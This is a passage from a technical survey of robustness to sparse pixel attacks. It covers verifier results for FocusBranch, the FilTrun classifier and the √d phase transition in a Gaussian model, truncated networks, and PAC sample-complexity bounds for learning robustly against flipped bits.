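Both kinds of splitting help. On one fully connected network at k = 5, FocusBranch verified 61 images with both, 56 when it always started at level k, and 49 when it could only add pixels one at a time.

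### Results at five pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks at k = 5, using 100 images for each. They excluded images that the network misclassified and images with a known adversarial example within the budget. σ-zero found most of these examples, and the verifiers found others. The remaining images are the candidates. Each verifier had 30 minutes per image on a server with four H100 GPUs.

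| Networks | Neurons per network | Images × networks | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with ℓ0 bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 384–1,536 | 600 | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) |
| Five convolutional | 3,604–4,504 | 500 | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) |

FocusBranch averaged 75 seconds per verified image on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones, excluding images on which it ran out of time. The original CoVerD, with its box bounds, verified only one instance on the fully connected networks and 99 on the convolutional ones.

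These percentages are shares of the candidates, so they are higher than certified accuracy. FocusBranch verified 61.2% of all images on the fully connected networks and 54.8% on the convolutional ones. The true robust accuracy on these images is at most 70.2% and 63.8%, only nine points higher in each case, because the rest were misclassified or had a known adversarial example. The 67 images already mentioned for one convolutional MNIST network were all of its candidates, so its robust accuracy on the 100 images is exactly 67%, which is more precise than most results on sparse attacks.

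In the main experiment, FocusBranch's large lead over the earlier verifier on convolutional networks comes mostly from better use of the GPUs, but its lead on fully connected networks does not. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison without batches or parallel processing at five and six pixels, and added two networks at three pixels. On the fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 292 instances and the earlier verifier 197, and FocusBranch was 5.5 times faster on those that both verified. On the convolutional networks, it verified fewer instances than the earlier verifier, 140 against 155, and was only about 1.1 times faster.

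Convolutional networks gain little from the new kind of node because each unit in their early layers depends on only a small region of the image. If a node allows even one changed pixel to be anywhere, the bound for every unit has to cover the case where that pixel falls in the unit's region. The planner therefore almost always starts at level k, where FocusBranch and the earlier tool split the problem in the same way.

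Training also affects the results. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained in a way designed to make sparse robustness easier to prove. One of these five was a retrained version of the sixth, and FocusBranch verified 61 of 100 images on it, compared with 47 on the original.

Verification quickly gets harder as the number of changed pixels grows. Across all the networks tested, FocusBranch verified 99.8% of candidates at three pixels and 98.8% at four, but on the 11 networks tested at six pixels it verified only 57%. Some images whose proofs take close to the time limit can be verified in one run and time out in another, because small differences in measured times can lead the planner to choose a different plan. The choice of plan doesn't affect whether a finished proof is valid.

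A proof is valid only if the software implements the mathematics correctly. The widely used linear bound propagation program auto_LiRPA reported some images as verified even though other tools had found adversarial examples within the budget. Deng and colleagues traced the problem to its code, which assumed that every input value lies between 0 and 1. This was false for networks that rescale their inputs. Their own guarantee also depends on the exact solver being correct.

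### The distance to ImageNet

The largest network that Deng and colleagues tried has 34,688 neurons and classifies MNIST digits. They tested it only against changes to three pixels, on ten images, and verified eight of nine candidates in an average of 13 minutes each. On their only CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,852 neurons, FocusBranch verified four of five candidates against three-pixel changes in about five minutes each. The linear bounds were so loose on both networks that the exact solver had to do much of the work.

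A ResNet-50 computes roughly ten million unit values for an ImageNet photograph, about 300 times as many as the largest of these networks and 2,000 times as many as the largest one tested at five pixels. The photograph also has about a billion times as many sets of five pixels as an MNIST image, and attacks on ImageNet usually change 50 pixels. Neither covering designs nor the new nodes are close to certifying an ordinary network of that size. Randomised ablation can give certificates at this scale because its proof does not have to analyse the network. Deng and colleagues suggest combining their method with tighter ReLU approximations, which could prove more nodes safe before they need splitting, but each bound would take longer to calculate.

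## The best possible classifier on Gaussian data

Verification can show how robust one network is, but not whether another classifier would do better. Finding that out requires a model of how the data are generated. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) uses a model simple enough to solve almost completely.

### Two Gaussian clouds

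The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Coordinate i equals yμᵢ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ. Delgosha and colleagues solve the case where the noise is independent across coordinates and the classifier can depend on all the μᵢ and σᵢ and on the budget k.

Rescaling a coordinate does not affect how many coordinates an attacker has changed, so only the ratio νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ matters. We call this ratio the strength of the coordinate and assume it is positive. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights μᵢ/σᵢ². Its error is Φ̄(‖ν‖), where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t and ‖ν‖ is the square root of the sum of squared strengths. Delgosha and colleagues fix ‖ν‖ = 1, which makes this error 15.9%.

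The robust error of a classifier is the probability that an attacker who sees both x and y can make it misclassify x by replacing up to k coordinates with any real numbers. The optimal robust error, L*(k), is the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve. It is 15.9% for k = 0 and never exceeds 50%, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%.

### FilTrun

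An unbounded change to a single input coordinate can shift any weighted sum of the coordinates by any amount, so a robust classifier has to be nonlinear. Delgosha and colleagues propose FilTrun, a classifier with two unusual steps, filtration and truncation.

1. **Filtration.** Discard a set of coordinates chosen in advance.
2. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its weight.
3. **Truncation.** Drop the k largest and the k smallest products.
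4. Add up the rest and return the sign of the total.

Suppose there are seven coordinates, the correct label is +1 and k = 1. The attacker replaces the first coordinate with an extreme value.

| Input | Products | Plain sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Attacked | −50, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | −49.0 | 0.5 |

The plain sum now gives the wrong label, but the truncated sum still gives the right one. No other single change does more damage. Lowering a product never raises the truncated sum, so the attacker's best move is to make the largest product very negative. FilTrun then drops the fake value at one end and the largest remaining genuine value at the other. In general, changing k coordinates can at worst remove the 2k largest products from the plain sum. With k = 2, this leaves 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so seven coordinates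 are too few to withstand two changes here.

### An attack that erases the label

Any attack gives a lower bound on L*(k), since no classifier can do better against the worst attack than against that one. Delgosha and colleagues designed an attack that removes all information about the label from the coordinates it targets.

Take one coordinate with σ = 1. Its values follow a bell curve f₊ centred on μ if the label is +1, and a bell curve f₋ centred on −μ if the label is −1. When the label is +1, the attacker does the following:

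- If the value x is negative, it already points to the wrong label, and the attacker leaves it alone.
- If x is positive, the attacker keeps it with probability f₋(x)/f₊(x), which equals exp(−2μx), and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1.

When the label is −1, the attacker does the same with the signs reversed. (The formula printed in 2021 mistakenly swaps keeping and replacing.) Under either label, the density of the kept values is then the lower of the two curves at every point. The replacements are equally frequent under both labels and come from the same distribution, so the coordinate gives a classifier no information about the label.

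When ν is small, the two curves nearly coincide, so the attacker has to replace a coordinate of strength ν with probability only about 0.8ν. With 784 coordinates of equal strength, each has ν = 1/28. The attacker then replaces a coordinate whose value is 2 about 13% of the time, and replaces about 22 coordinates on average.

The number of replacements varies from input to input, so Delgosha and colleagues set the attacker's budget at ln d times the total strength of the targeted coordinates. The attacker needs more replacements than that with probability at most 1/ln d, and in that case leaves the input unchanged. If the coordinates outside the targeted set have combined strength r (again the root of the sum of squares), every classifier has a robust error of at least Φ̄(r) − 1/ln d.

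The attacker can make half as many changes by flipping the sign of x, with half the original probability, instead of replacing it. Each coordinate then follows the average of the two curves under either label.

### The threshold near √d

Suppose all d coordinates have the same strength, 1/√d. Erasing all of them takes about d × 0.8/√d = 0.8√d replacements on average, so an attacker whose budget is well above √d can reduce any classifier to guessing.

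For smaller budgets, FilTrun can keep all the coordinates. Before the attack, its weighted sum has a mean of 1 (for the label +1) and a standard deviation of 1. The largest products in the sum are about √(2 ln d)/√d, and the attacker can remove 2k of them, so the sum falls by at most about 2k√(2 ln d)/√d. If k is much smaller than √(d/ln d), this drop is negligible and the error stays near 15.9%.

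The exact bounds in the paper are

L*(k) ≤ 1/√(2 ln d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 ln d)/√d) and L*(√d · ln d) ≥ 1/2 − 1/ln d.

As d grows, a budget of d^0.49 does no harm, but a budget of d^0.51 makes classification impossible. Delgosha and colleagues call this a phase transition. Below the threshold there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since the robust classifier is nearly as accurate on clean inputs as the best classifier.

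### What the bounds give at real sizes

For k = 1, the upper bound works out as follows.

| d | First term | Second term | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 27.4% | 86.1% | 113.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 37.0% |

For an MNIST-sized image (d = 784), the upper bound on the error exceeds 100% even if only one pixel is changed, so it is useless. It drops below 50%, the error of random guessing, only at about 30,000 coordinates. Its first term accounts for the chance that some product is unusually large, and it shrinks so slowly that it falls below 5% only with more than 10⁸⁶ coordinates. The lower bound is also weak at d = 784, where it requires a budget of 187 changes and guarantees an error of only 35%.

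Much of this slack comes from the proof, which bounds the effect of the attacker's changes by 8k times the largest product when 2k times is enough. The classifier itself does much better than the proof guarantees. Directly estimating the 2k largest of 784 products gives a robust error of about 22% for k = 1, 34% for k = 3 and 47% for k = 5. From k = 6 on, truncation with equal weights does worse than always giving the same answer. The sign-flipping attack makes about 11 changes on average and needs more than 20 on fewer than 1% of inputs, so at k = 20 no classifier can get its error below about 49%. With 784 coordinates, the optimal error therefore climbs from 16% to nearly 50% before k reaches √d = 28.

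### When some coordinates are stronger than others

Erasing a coordinate of strength ν uses a share of the attacker's budget proportional to ν and removes ν² from the sum of squared strengths. The attacker therefore removes the most per unit of budget by erasing the strongest coordinates, which are also the ones that FilTrun discards.

Suppose the strongest coordinates account for a share c² of the sum of squared strengths, and let b be the sum of their strengths. An attacker with a budget of b · ln d can erase these coordinates, so every classifier has an error of at least Φ̄(√(1 − c²)) − 1/ln d. If the attacker's budget is only b/ln d, FilTrun can discard essentially the same coordinates and reach an error that approaches Φ̄(√(1 − c²)) as d grows.

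Truncating the remaining coordinates does little harm because none is stronger than the weakest coordinate in the strong group. If that coordinate has strength v, then b · v is at most the group's sum of squares, which is at most 1. With a budget of b/ln d, the product of the budget and v is therefore at most 1/ln d, and this reduction more than offsets the factor of √(2 ln d) from the noise. The two budgets differ by a factor of (ln d)², which is 44 for d = 784 and 191 for a million coordinates. This gap is large in practice, but it grows more slowly than any positive power of d. If the noise is correlated across coordinates, the bounds need not meet, and the optimal error is still unknown.

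Delgosha and colleagues illustrate filtration with an example in which one coordinate has strength d^(−1/3) and all the others have strength about d^(−1/2). With a million coordinates, the strongest is ten times as strong as any other, yet discarding it raises the clean error by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Their upper bound depends on the strongest coordinate that FilTrun keeps, so discarding this one extends the guarantee from budgets below d^(1/3) to budgets below d^(1/2). They conclude that keeping the most informative coordinate can do more harm than good.

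That is true of the guarantee but not of the classifier in this example. Only one of the 2k products that an attacker can remove belongs to the strong coordinate, and that product is usually around 0.01, so keeping it would hardly matter. Filtration helps when there are many strong coordinates. Suppose 50 coordinates of strength 0.1 supply half of the sum of squares, and a million weak ones supply the other half. If FilTrun keeps every coordinate, an attacker who can change ten of them can make it misclassify roughly 90% of inputs. If it discards the 50 strong coordinates, its error is about 27% under the same attack and about 24% without an attack.

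Another of the paper's examples has no threshold. Its coordinates come in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and every block contributes equally to the sum of squares. Larger blocks take more of the budget to erase. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a budget of d^α erases a share 2α of the sum of squares, which leaves an error of Φ̄(√(1 − 2α)). The paper has Φ̄(1 − 2α), which does not follow from its definitions. The table gives the optimal robust error in percent as d goes to infinity.

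| Evidence | No attack | k ≈ d^(1/8) | k ≈ d^(1/4) | k ≈ d^(3/8) | k well above d^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 50 |
| In doubling blocks | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 50 |

In the second row, robustness costs accuracy, because FilTrun has to discard coordinates that would have been useful on clean inputs.

### Other kinds of noise

The √d threshold does not require Gaussian noise. In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) let every coordinate have mean yc/√d, for a constant c, and independent noise from the same known density q. Their classifier replaces each coordinate with its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the value is under one label than the other. It then drops the k largest and k smallest ratios and adds the rest.

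For budgets below d^(1/2 − ε), with any fixed ε > 0, the error approaches Φ̄(c√I), the lowest possible error without an attacker. I is the Fisher information of the noise density q, the integral of q′²/q, which measures how much a small shift changes the density. Budgets above d^(1/2 + ε) again reduce every classifier to guessing. Gaussian noise with variance 1 has I = 1. Noise with density proportional to exp(−az⁴), with a chosen to make the variance 1, has I of about 1.37. For c = 1, changing from the Gaussian noise to this noise lowers the error without an attacker from 15.9% to 12.1%, but the threshold stays at √d.

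The proof requires q to be smooth and positive on the whole real line, which rules out noise confined to a fixed range and data that take only a few distinct values.

### Networks with a truncated first layer

When the noise is independent, sorting is enough to choose which coordinates to discard. In general, the choice requires a search over subsets, which Delgosha and colleagues (2024) say takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that a truncated classifier can work without filtration if its weights minimise the robust error, because giving a coordinate zero weight has the same effect as discarding it. In the Gaussian model with independent noise, the number of altered coordinates such a classifier tolerates grows as almost the same power of d as for the best possible classifier.

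Nobody knows the best weights for real images, so Beliaev and colleagues look for good ones with adversarial training. In their MNIST network, every unit of the first layer computes a truncated sum, dropping the ten largest and ten smallest products. They trained it on examples from Sparse-RS, a random search attack, with a budget of ten pixels and 300 queries. For CIFAR-10 they put a truncation step in front of VGG-19, a convolutional network. The attacker could set pixels far outside their normal range. The table gives accuracy in percent for four adversarially trained networks.

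| Network | Clean | k = 3, 300 queries | k = 3, 5,000 queries | k = 8, 300 queries | k = 8, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no truncation | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, truncation | 98.7 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 85.9 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no truncation | 87.7 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 52.9 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, truncation | 87.3 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 53.1 |

Truncation greatly improves robust accuracy here and barely lowers clean accuracy. But robust accuracy was still falling steeply at 5,000 queries, so a longer search would probably lower it further.

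Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024) changed the design in the journal version of *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*. They multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, set the k largest and k smallest products to zero and pass the rest to an ordinary network. This preserves the image's layout and slows prediction by less than 25%. They tested 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 against Sparse-RS, with 12 pixels, 10,000 queries, five restarts and pixel values kept in the valid range. The best truncated networks had robust accuracies of 50% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES networks without truncation did about as well at similar budgets under sparse-AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so truncation has no clear lead over good training against sparse attacks when pixel values stay in range.

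Truncation has a clear advantage when pixel values can vary widely. When Beliaev and colleagues let pixels take values between −50 and 50 instead of 0 and 1, networks without truncation failed on all 100 images after a few changes. The truncated networks resisted the attack until the number of pixels it could change was well above the number of products they drop at each end.

The attack in these comparisons, which used 500 queries, was weak. The networks that drop 50 products at each end had higher robust accuracy against the unlimited attacker than against the one who had to stay in range. A perfect attack could not produce this result, because the unlimited attacker can make every change that the other can. Sparse-RS wasted its queries on extreme values that truncation removes. Beliaev and colleagues did not test an attack designed for truncation, and they acknowledge that an attacker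 who knows the weights could choose moderate values that escape it. They argue that such an attack would add little because Sparse-RS already does so much damage, but their own comparison makes this doubtful.

### Which assumptions fail for images

The Gaussian analysis allows unlimited values, but pixels have a fixed range, which removes much of the need for truncation. If every coordinate must stay between −B and B, changing k of them shifts a sum with equal weights of 1/√d by at most 2Bk/√d, which is harmless when k is well below √d. The fixed range hardly hinders the label-erasing attack, because its replacement values are all moderate. Truncation also cannot easily separate altered pixels from genuine ones in MNIST, where many genuine pixels are fully black or nearly white. Beliaev and colleagues (2024) give this as the likely reason truncation helped less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.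 Adding truncation to adversarial training gave no improvement on MNIST against Pointwise, an attack not used in training.

The lower bound assumes that noise is independent across coordinates, so it does not apply to images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A classifier can often infer an erased pixel from the ones around it, and an attack that treats pixels separately may then fail to erase the label.

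In the model, each coordinate provides evidence for one label on its own, and the best classifier without an attacker adds up this evidence. In a photograph, a single pixel provides almost no evidence about whether the image contains a cat or a dog, because the animal can be anywhere and in any colour. The information is in combinations of pixels, which the model leaves out.

The √d threshold assumes that ‖ν‖ stays at 1 as d grows, which fixes the clean error but makes each coordinate weaker. For other values of ‖ν‖, the threshold is near ‖ν‖√d. If each coordinate kept the same strength as d grew, ‖ν‖ would grow like √d, and the attacker would have to change a fixed share of all coordinates. Neither rule predicts how many pixels an attacker needs to change in a real image, because raising the resolution neither divides a fixed amount of evidence among more pixels nor adds independent evidence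 with each new pixel.

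## How many training examples robustness to flipped bits requires

The best classifiers for the Gaussian model depend on the mean and noise level of every coordinate. In practice, a learner has to estimate such parameters from examples, and it may need more examples to be robust. Most theory on this point deals with inputs that are strings of d bits. A sparse attacker may flip up to k bits of each test input, but the training examples are clean.

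### Learning without an attacker

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard framework. A target rule from a known class produces the true labels. A learner receives m labelled inputs, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, this classifier must have error at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution. The sample complexity is the smallest m that is enough for every target in the class and every distribution.

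Monotone conjunctions are rules such as "positive if bits 3, 8 and 21 are all 1". To learn one, start with the conjunction of all d bits, go through the positive examples and drop every bit that is 0 in any of them. What remains agrees with all the examples. A rule with an error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and there are 2^d conjunctions, so

m = (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

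examples are enough. For d = 784, an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, that is about 55,000.

### Two meanings of robust error

An attacker who changes an input may also change its true label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of handling this. Let h be the classifier, c the target function, x the original input and x′ an input that differs from x in at most k bits.

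- **Exact-in-the-ball error:** the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′. The classifier has to be right about the changed input.
- **Constant-in-the-ball error:** the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′. The classifier has to keep giving the label of the original input.

Attacks and certificates for images use the constant-in-the-ball definition. This definition requires only the label of the original image, whereas the exact-in-the-ball definition requires the true label of every image the attacker can produce from it.

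The two definitions give the same error if no permitted change alters the true label, but otherwise their values can differ greatly. Suppose the target is positive when an odd number of three particular bits are 1, so flipping any one of them changes the true label. A classifier that computes this rule perfectly has an exact-in-the-ball error of 0 however many bits the attacker flips, but its constant-in-the-ball error is 100% if the attacker can flip even one bit. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a lower constant-in-the-ball error, 50% on uniformly random strings.

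The same thing happens with conjunctions. If the target requires three bits to be 1, then one random string in eight is positive and three in eight are one flip away from positive. The target therefore has a constant-in-the-ball error of 50% for k = 1, compared with 12.5% for always answering "negative". Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that always answering "negative" has a lower error of this kind than the target for every monotone conjunction.

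Gourdeau suggests choosing the definition of robustness to suit the problem. Boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are well separated, so it makes sense to require that a classifier's label stay the same when the input is perturbed. In MNIST, a perturbation can easily turn a three into an eight, and the label should then change too.

### One flipped bit and an unlucky distribution

PAC guarantees hold for every distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for exact-in-the-ball error, even against an attacker who can flip only one bit.

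Their simplest example has two possible targets, one that copies bit 1 and one that copies bit 2. In the data, these two bits always agree. Both targets therefore give every training example the same label, so even unlimited data cannot show which is right. If the attacker flips bit 1, the targets disagree, and any classifier's prediction is wrong under one of them. Its robust errors against the two targets add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

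The argument works for every class except those with a single rule and those with just two rules that disagree on every string. In any other class, some two rules agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second by flipping one bit at a time, some flip takes the rules from agreeing to disagreeing. When the data consist only of the string just before that flip, no sample can distinguish the rules, but flipping one bit is enough to make them disagree. The full proof uses a less extreme distribution, in which every string is possible but the informative ones are so rare that a sample of polynomial size probably contains none.

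The attacker in these examples succeeds by moving inputs outside the region that the data come from. Gourdeau concedes that if one feature duplicates another, an input in which they differ may be meaningless, and that it may be unfair to expect a classifier to handle it. The constant-in-the-ball definition avoids this difficulty, but not in a satisfying way. Under that definition, every rule that copies one bit has a robust error of 100%, because a single flip reverses its output. The learner only has to do about as well as the best rule in the class, so it can return any of them.

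For constant-in-the-ball error, there are guarantees that hold for every distribution. As Ashtiani and colleagues recount, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever changes the attacker may make. But the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the class, because there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner restricted to it can robustly learn. A classifier makes a robust error if it mislabels the input or if the input lies too close to the classifier's own boundary. The regions near the boundaries can form a much more complicated family than the classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a learner can stay within the class if this family also has finite VC dimension.

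The 2019 bound on the number of training examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still describes the known bounds as exponential. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to linear growth using bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their votes. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) treats the agnostic case, in which no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly. A bound that depends only on the VC dimension is the same for every budget k.

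### Why conjunctions can need exponentially many examples

Exact-in-the-ball robustness can require many training examples even when the data are uniformly random strings. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that learning monotone conjunctions under these conditions takes at least 2^(κk) examples, for any κ below 2 and large enough k and d.

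The hard targets are conjunctions of 2k bits. A random string satisfies one with probability 2^(−2k), which is about one in a million for k = 10. A training set of 60,000 random strings, the size of MNIST's, contains no positive example 94% of the time. A learner that then always answers "negative" has a clean error of about one in a million. But if at least ten of the twenty relevant bits are already 1, which is true of 59% of all strings, the attacker can make the true label positive by setting the rest to 1. The classifier still answers "negative" and is wrong.

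No other classifier avoids the problem. Suppose the target is one of two 20-bit conjunctions that share no bits. A sample with only negative examples fits both. On about 83% of strings, ten flips are enough to make the two conjunctions disagree, so any classifier has a robust error of at least 41% against one of them. With κ = 1.7, the theorem gives a minimum of 131,072 examples for k = 10. When κ is close to 2, each additional flip nearly quadruples the minimum.

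Each positive example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant bits. With d = 784, fourteen positives are enough to identify a 20-bit target exactly at least 95% of the time, and once the target is identified, no attack works. But collecting fourteen positives takes about 15 million training examples.

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, this problem is trivial. A classifier that always predicts "negative" has a robust error of one in a million, because the original label is almost always negative and the prediction never changes. The need for exponentially many training examples comes from requiring the classifier to detect when the flips have made the true label positive.

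### Budgets of order log d

Gourdeau and colleagues show that monotone conjunctions can be learned from polynomially many examples if the attacker can flip only about log d bits. The table illustrates why, using k = 10 and uniformly random strings.

| Bits in the conjunction | One positive example in | Strings within ten flips of a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 58.8% |
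| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4.9% |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 0.1% |

A learner can identify a short conjunction exactly because positive examples are common. If the conjunction is long, the attacker can rarely satisfy it, so answering "negative" is nearly always right even under attack. The difficult conjunctions are in between, with lengths up to a few times k. When k = log₂ d, the number of examples needed to see a positive one of these grows only polynomially in d, but it can still be large. For d = 1,024 and k = 10, a conjunction of 30 bits has on average one positive in d³ examples, which is more than a billion.

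These results also hold for log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a fixed factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Bits may depend on each other slightly, but one bit cannot be a copy of another, so the distribution used in the one-bit example is not log-Lipschitz.

The 2022 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues extends the result to decision lists. A decision list is a series of rules of the form "if these bits have these values, answer positive", and the first rule that applies determines the label. The learner runs an ordinary PAC algorithm, but with a much lower target for clean error. Its list then differs from the true one only on strings with a tiny total probability, and the proof shows that few strings lie within log d flips of them.

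This guarantee is useless in practice because it requires such a low clean error. If each rule tests at most s bits, the number of examples needed is a polynomial in d whose degree is of order s·8^s·(1 + α)^(2s²). For uniform strings, this expression is 32 when s = 1 and 32,768 when s = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a method designed for robustness could do much better. They also leave open whether every class that can be learned from polynomially many examples can still be learned from polynomially many against log d flips on uniform strings. Linear classifiers are the most obvious untested case.

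Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, parities, such as the odd-number rule above, can be learned robustly against any budget, because a learner can identify them exactly from a modest number of examples on any log-Lipschitz distribution. This makes them among the easiest rules to learn robustly under this definition, although they are the most fragile under the other.

Robust learning can be computationally hard even with enough examples. Gourdeau and colleagues take any problem that is computationally hard to learn, write every bit 2k + 1 times and append the true label as one more bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from that last bit. Because an attacker can flip it, a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem, although it needs no more examples than before. The repeated bits keep the problem solvable in principle, because k flips cannot change the majority in any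 group of 2k + 1. This construction works under both definitions.

### Asking for labels and counterexamples

A learner that can ask for the true label of any string does not have to wait for a rare positive example. Its queries go to a source of true labels, such as a human expert, whereas an attacker's queries go to a classifier. The learner can learn a monotone conjunction exactly with d queries by starting with the string of all ones, which is always positive, and asking whether the label changes when each bit alone is set to 0.

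However, the strings a learner invents may be meaningless. In 1992, Baum and Lang found that people often could not make sense of the handwritten characters that one such algorithm gave them to label. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) therefore lets a learner query only strings within a few flips of a real example.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that conjunctions that may require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0 still take exponentially many examples or queries to learn robustly. This holds even though the queries, like a sparse attacker, stay close to real inputs. On uniform strings, 2^k examples and 2^(k−1) queries are not enough, and allowing queries farther from the examples does not change this. There are 2^(2k) ways to choose the required values of 2k bits, and each negative answer rules out only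 one of them. It is not known whether the same is true of monotone conjunctions.

Counterexamples help much more. The learner submits its current classifier and a training example, and receives either confirmation that the classifier is right on every string within λ flips of the example or one such string on which it is wrong.

If λ is smaller than k, this still does not give a guarantee for every distribution. Suppose that k = 3, λ = 2 and every training example is the string of all zeros. One possible target requires the first three bits to be 1, and the other requires the first four. Every string within two flips of the all-zeros string is negative under both targets, so no reply can help the learner distinguish them. An attacker with three flips can set the first three bits to 1, and the targets then disagree.

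With λ = k, Gourdeau and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for conjunctions that works for every distribution.

1. Start with a conjunction that requires every bit to be both 1 and 0, so that it is never satisfied.
2. For each positive training example, drop the requirements that the example violates.
3. Ask for a counterexample near each training example. The current conjunction contains every requirement of the target, so a counterexample must be a positive string that the classifier calls negative. Drop the requirements it violates and ask again.
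4. Move on when the reply confirms that there is no counterexample.

Each counterexample removes at least one of the 2d requirements, so training on m examples takes at most m + 2d queries. The final classifier has no robust errors on the training set, so the counting argument for ordinary PAC learning applies to its robust error. For d = 784, about 86,000 examples and 88,000 queries are enough for a robust error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the value of k.

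Gourdeau and colleagues describe adversarial training as an imperfect version of this procedure. It also searches near the training examples for inputs that the current model gets wrong, but its attack can miss a counterexample, and it gives the changed input the original label without checking that this label is still correct.

For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, the number of queries has no limit, because each counterexample can lie closer to the true boundary than the last. Gourdeau and colleagues get a finite number for ℓ2 changes by limiting the attacker's precision.

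### A bound for real-valued inputs

In their 2024 paper on adversarial training, Delgosha and colleagues study linear classifiers with FilTrun's truncation step, which drops the k largest and k smallest products. The attacker may again set k coordinates to any real numbers, and robust error has the constant-in-the-ball meaning. The learner chooses the weights that make the fewest robust errors on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error on new inputs exceeds that of the best possible weights by at most

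c·√(d·ln(2.718·m·[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)]/d)/m) + 5·√(2 ln(8/δ)/m),

where c is a universal constant. This holds for every distribution.

The proof counts how many different patterns of robust errors the weights can produce on the training set.

1. Truncation depends on the order of the products. The signs of the C(d, 2) differences between pairs of products determine this order.
2. Once the order is known, the label is the sign of an ordinary sum of d − 2k products. There are C(d, 2k) such sums.
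3. The worst attack leaves either the d − 2k smallest or the d − 2k largest of the original products in the sum. The same signs therefore also determine whether an attack can succeed.
4. Each of these signs comes from an ordinary linear function of the weights. As the weights vary, N such signs can form at most (2.718·N/d)^d patterns.

The number of patterns therefore grows only polynomially with m, although 2^m are conceivable. With so few patterns, weights that do well on a large training set are unlikely to have done so by chance.

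The bound depends on the budget k through the logarithm of C(d, 2k), so the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to k rather than exponentially. If d = 784, k = 10 and the unknown constant c is 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 8 million examples. The same calculation for an ordinary linear classifier without an attacker gives about 600,000, so the attack multiplies the requirement by about 13. With an attacker and 60,000 examples, the first term is 1.12, so the bound guarantees nothing.

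The theorem assumes a perfect attacker during training. This assumption is harmless for this class, because sorting the products finds the worst attack. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best weights, which is more demanding because the number of errors changes abruptly as the weights change. Neither step is easy for a neural network. The theorem also does not guarantee that the best truncated linear classifier is accurate, and for photographs it probably isn't.

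### Consequences for image classifiers

The one-bit impossibility and the exponential lower bound probably do not apply to photographs with a few changed pixels. Both results rely on targets whose true label can change when the attacker flips bits. Changing twenty pixels almost never turns a dog into a boat, so the learner can assume that the label stays the same. Adversarial training relies on this assumption when it gives attacked images their original labels. In the example with two identical bits, the learner has no such knowledge about the inputs that the attacker can reach.

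The results seem more relevant to tasks that resemble logical rules. For example, a program might be malicious only if it does several things together, so changing one feature could make a harmless program malicious. If the full combination is rare, an ordinary training set may contain no example of it. Collecting more ordinary programs would fix this slowly, and having experts label deliberately altered programs would probably help more.

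The positive results offer little reassurance about trained networks either. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network is usually at least on that order. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few for a bound linear in the VC dimension to guarantee anything, even without an attacker. Yet ordinary training reaches about 94% accuracy on test images.

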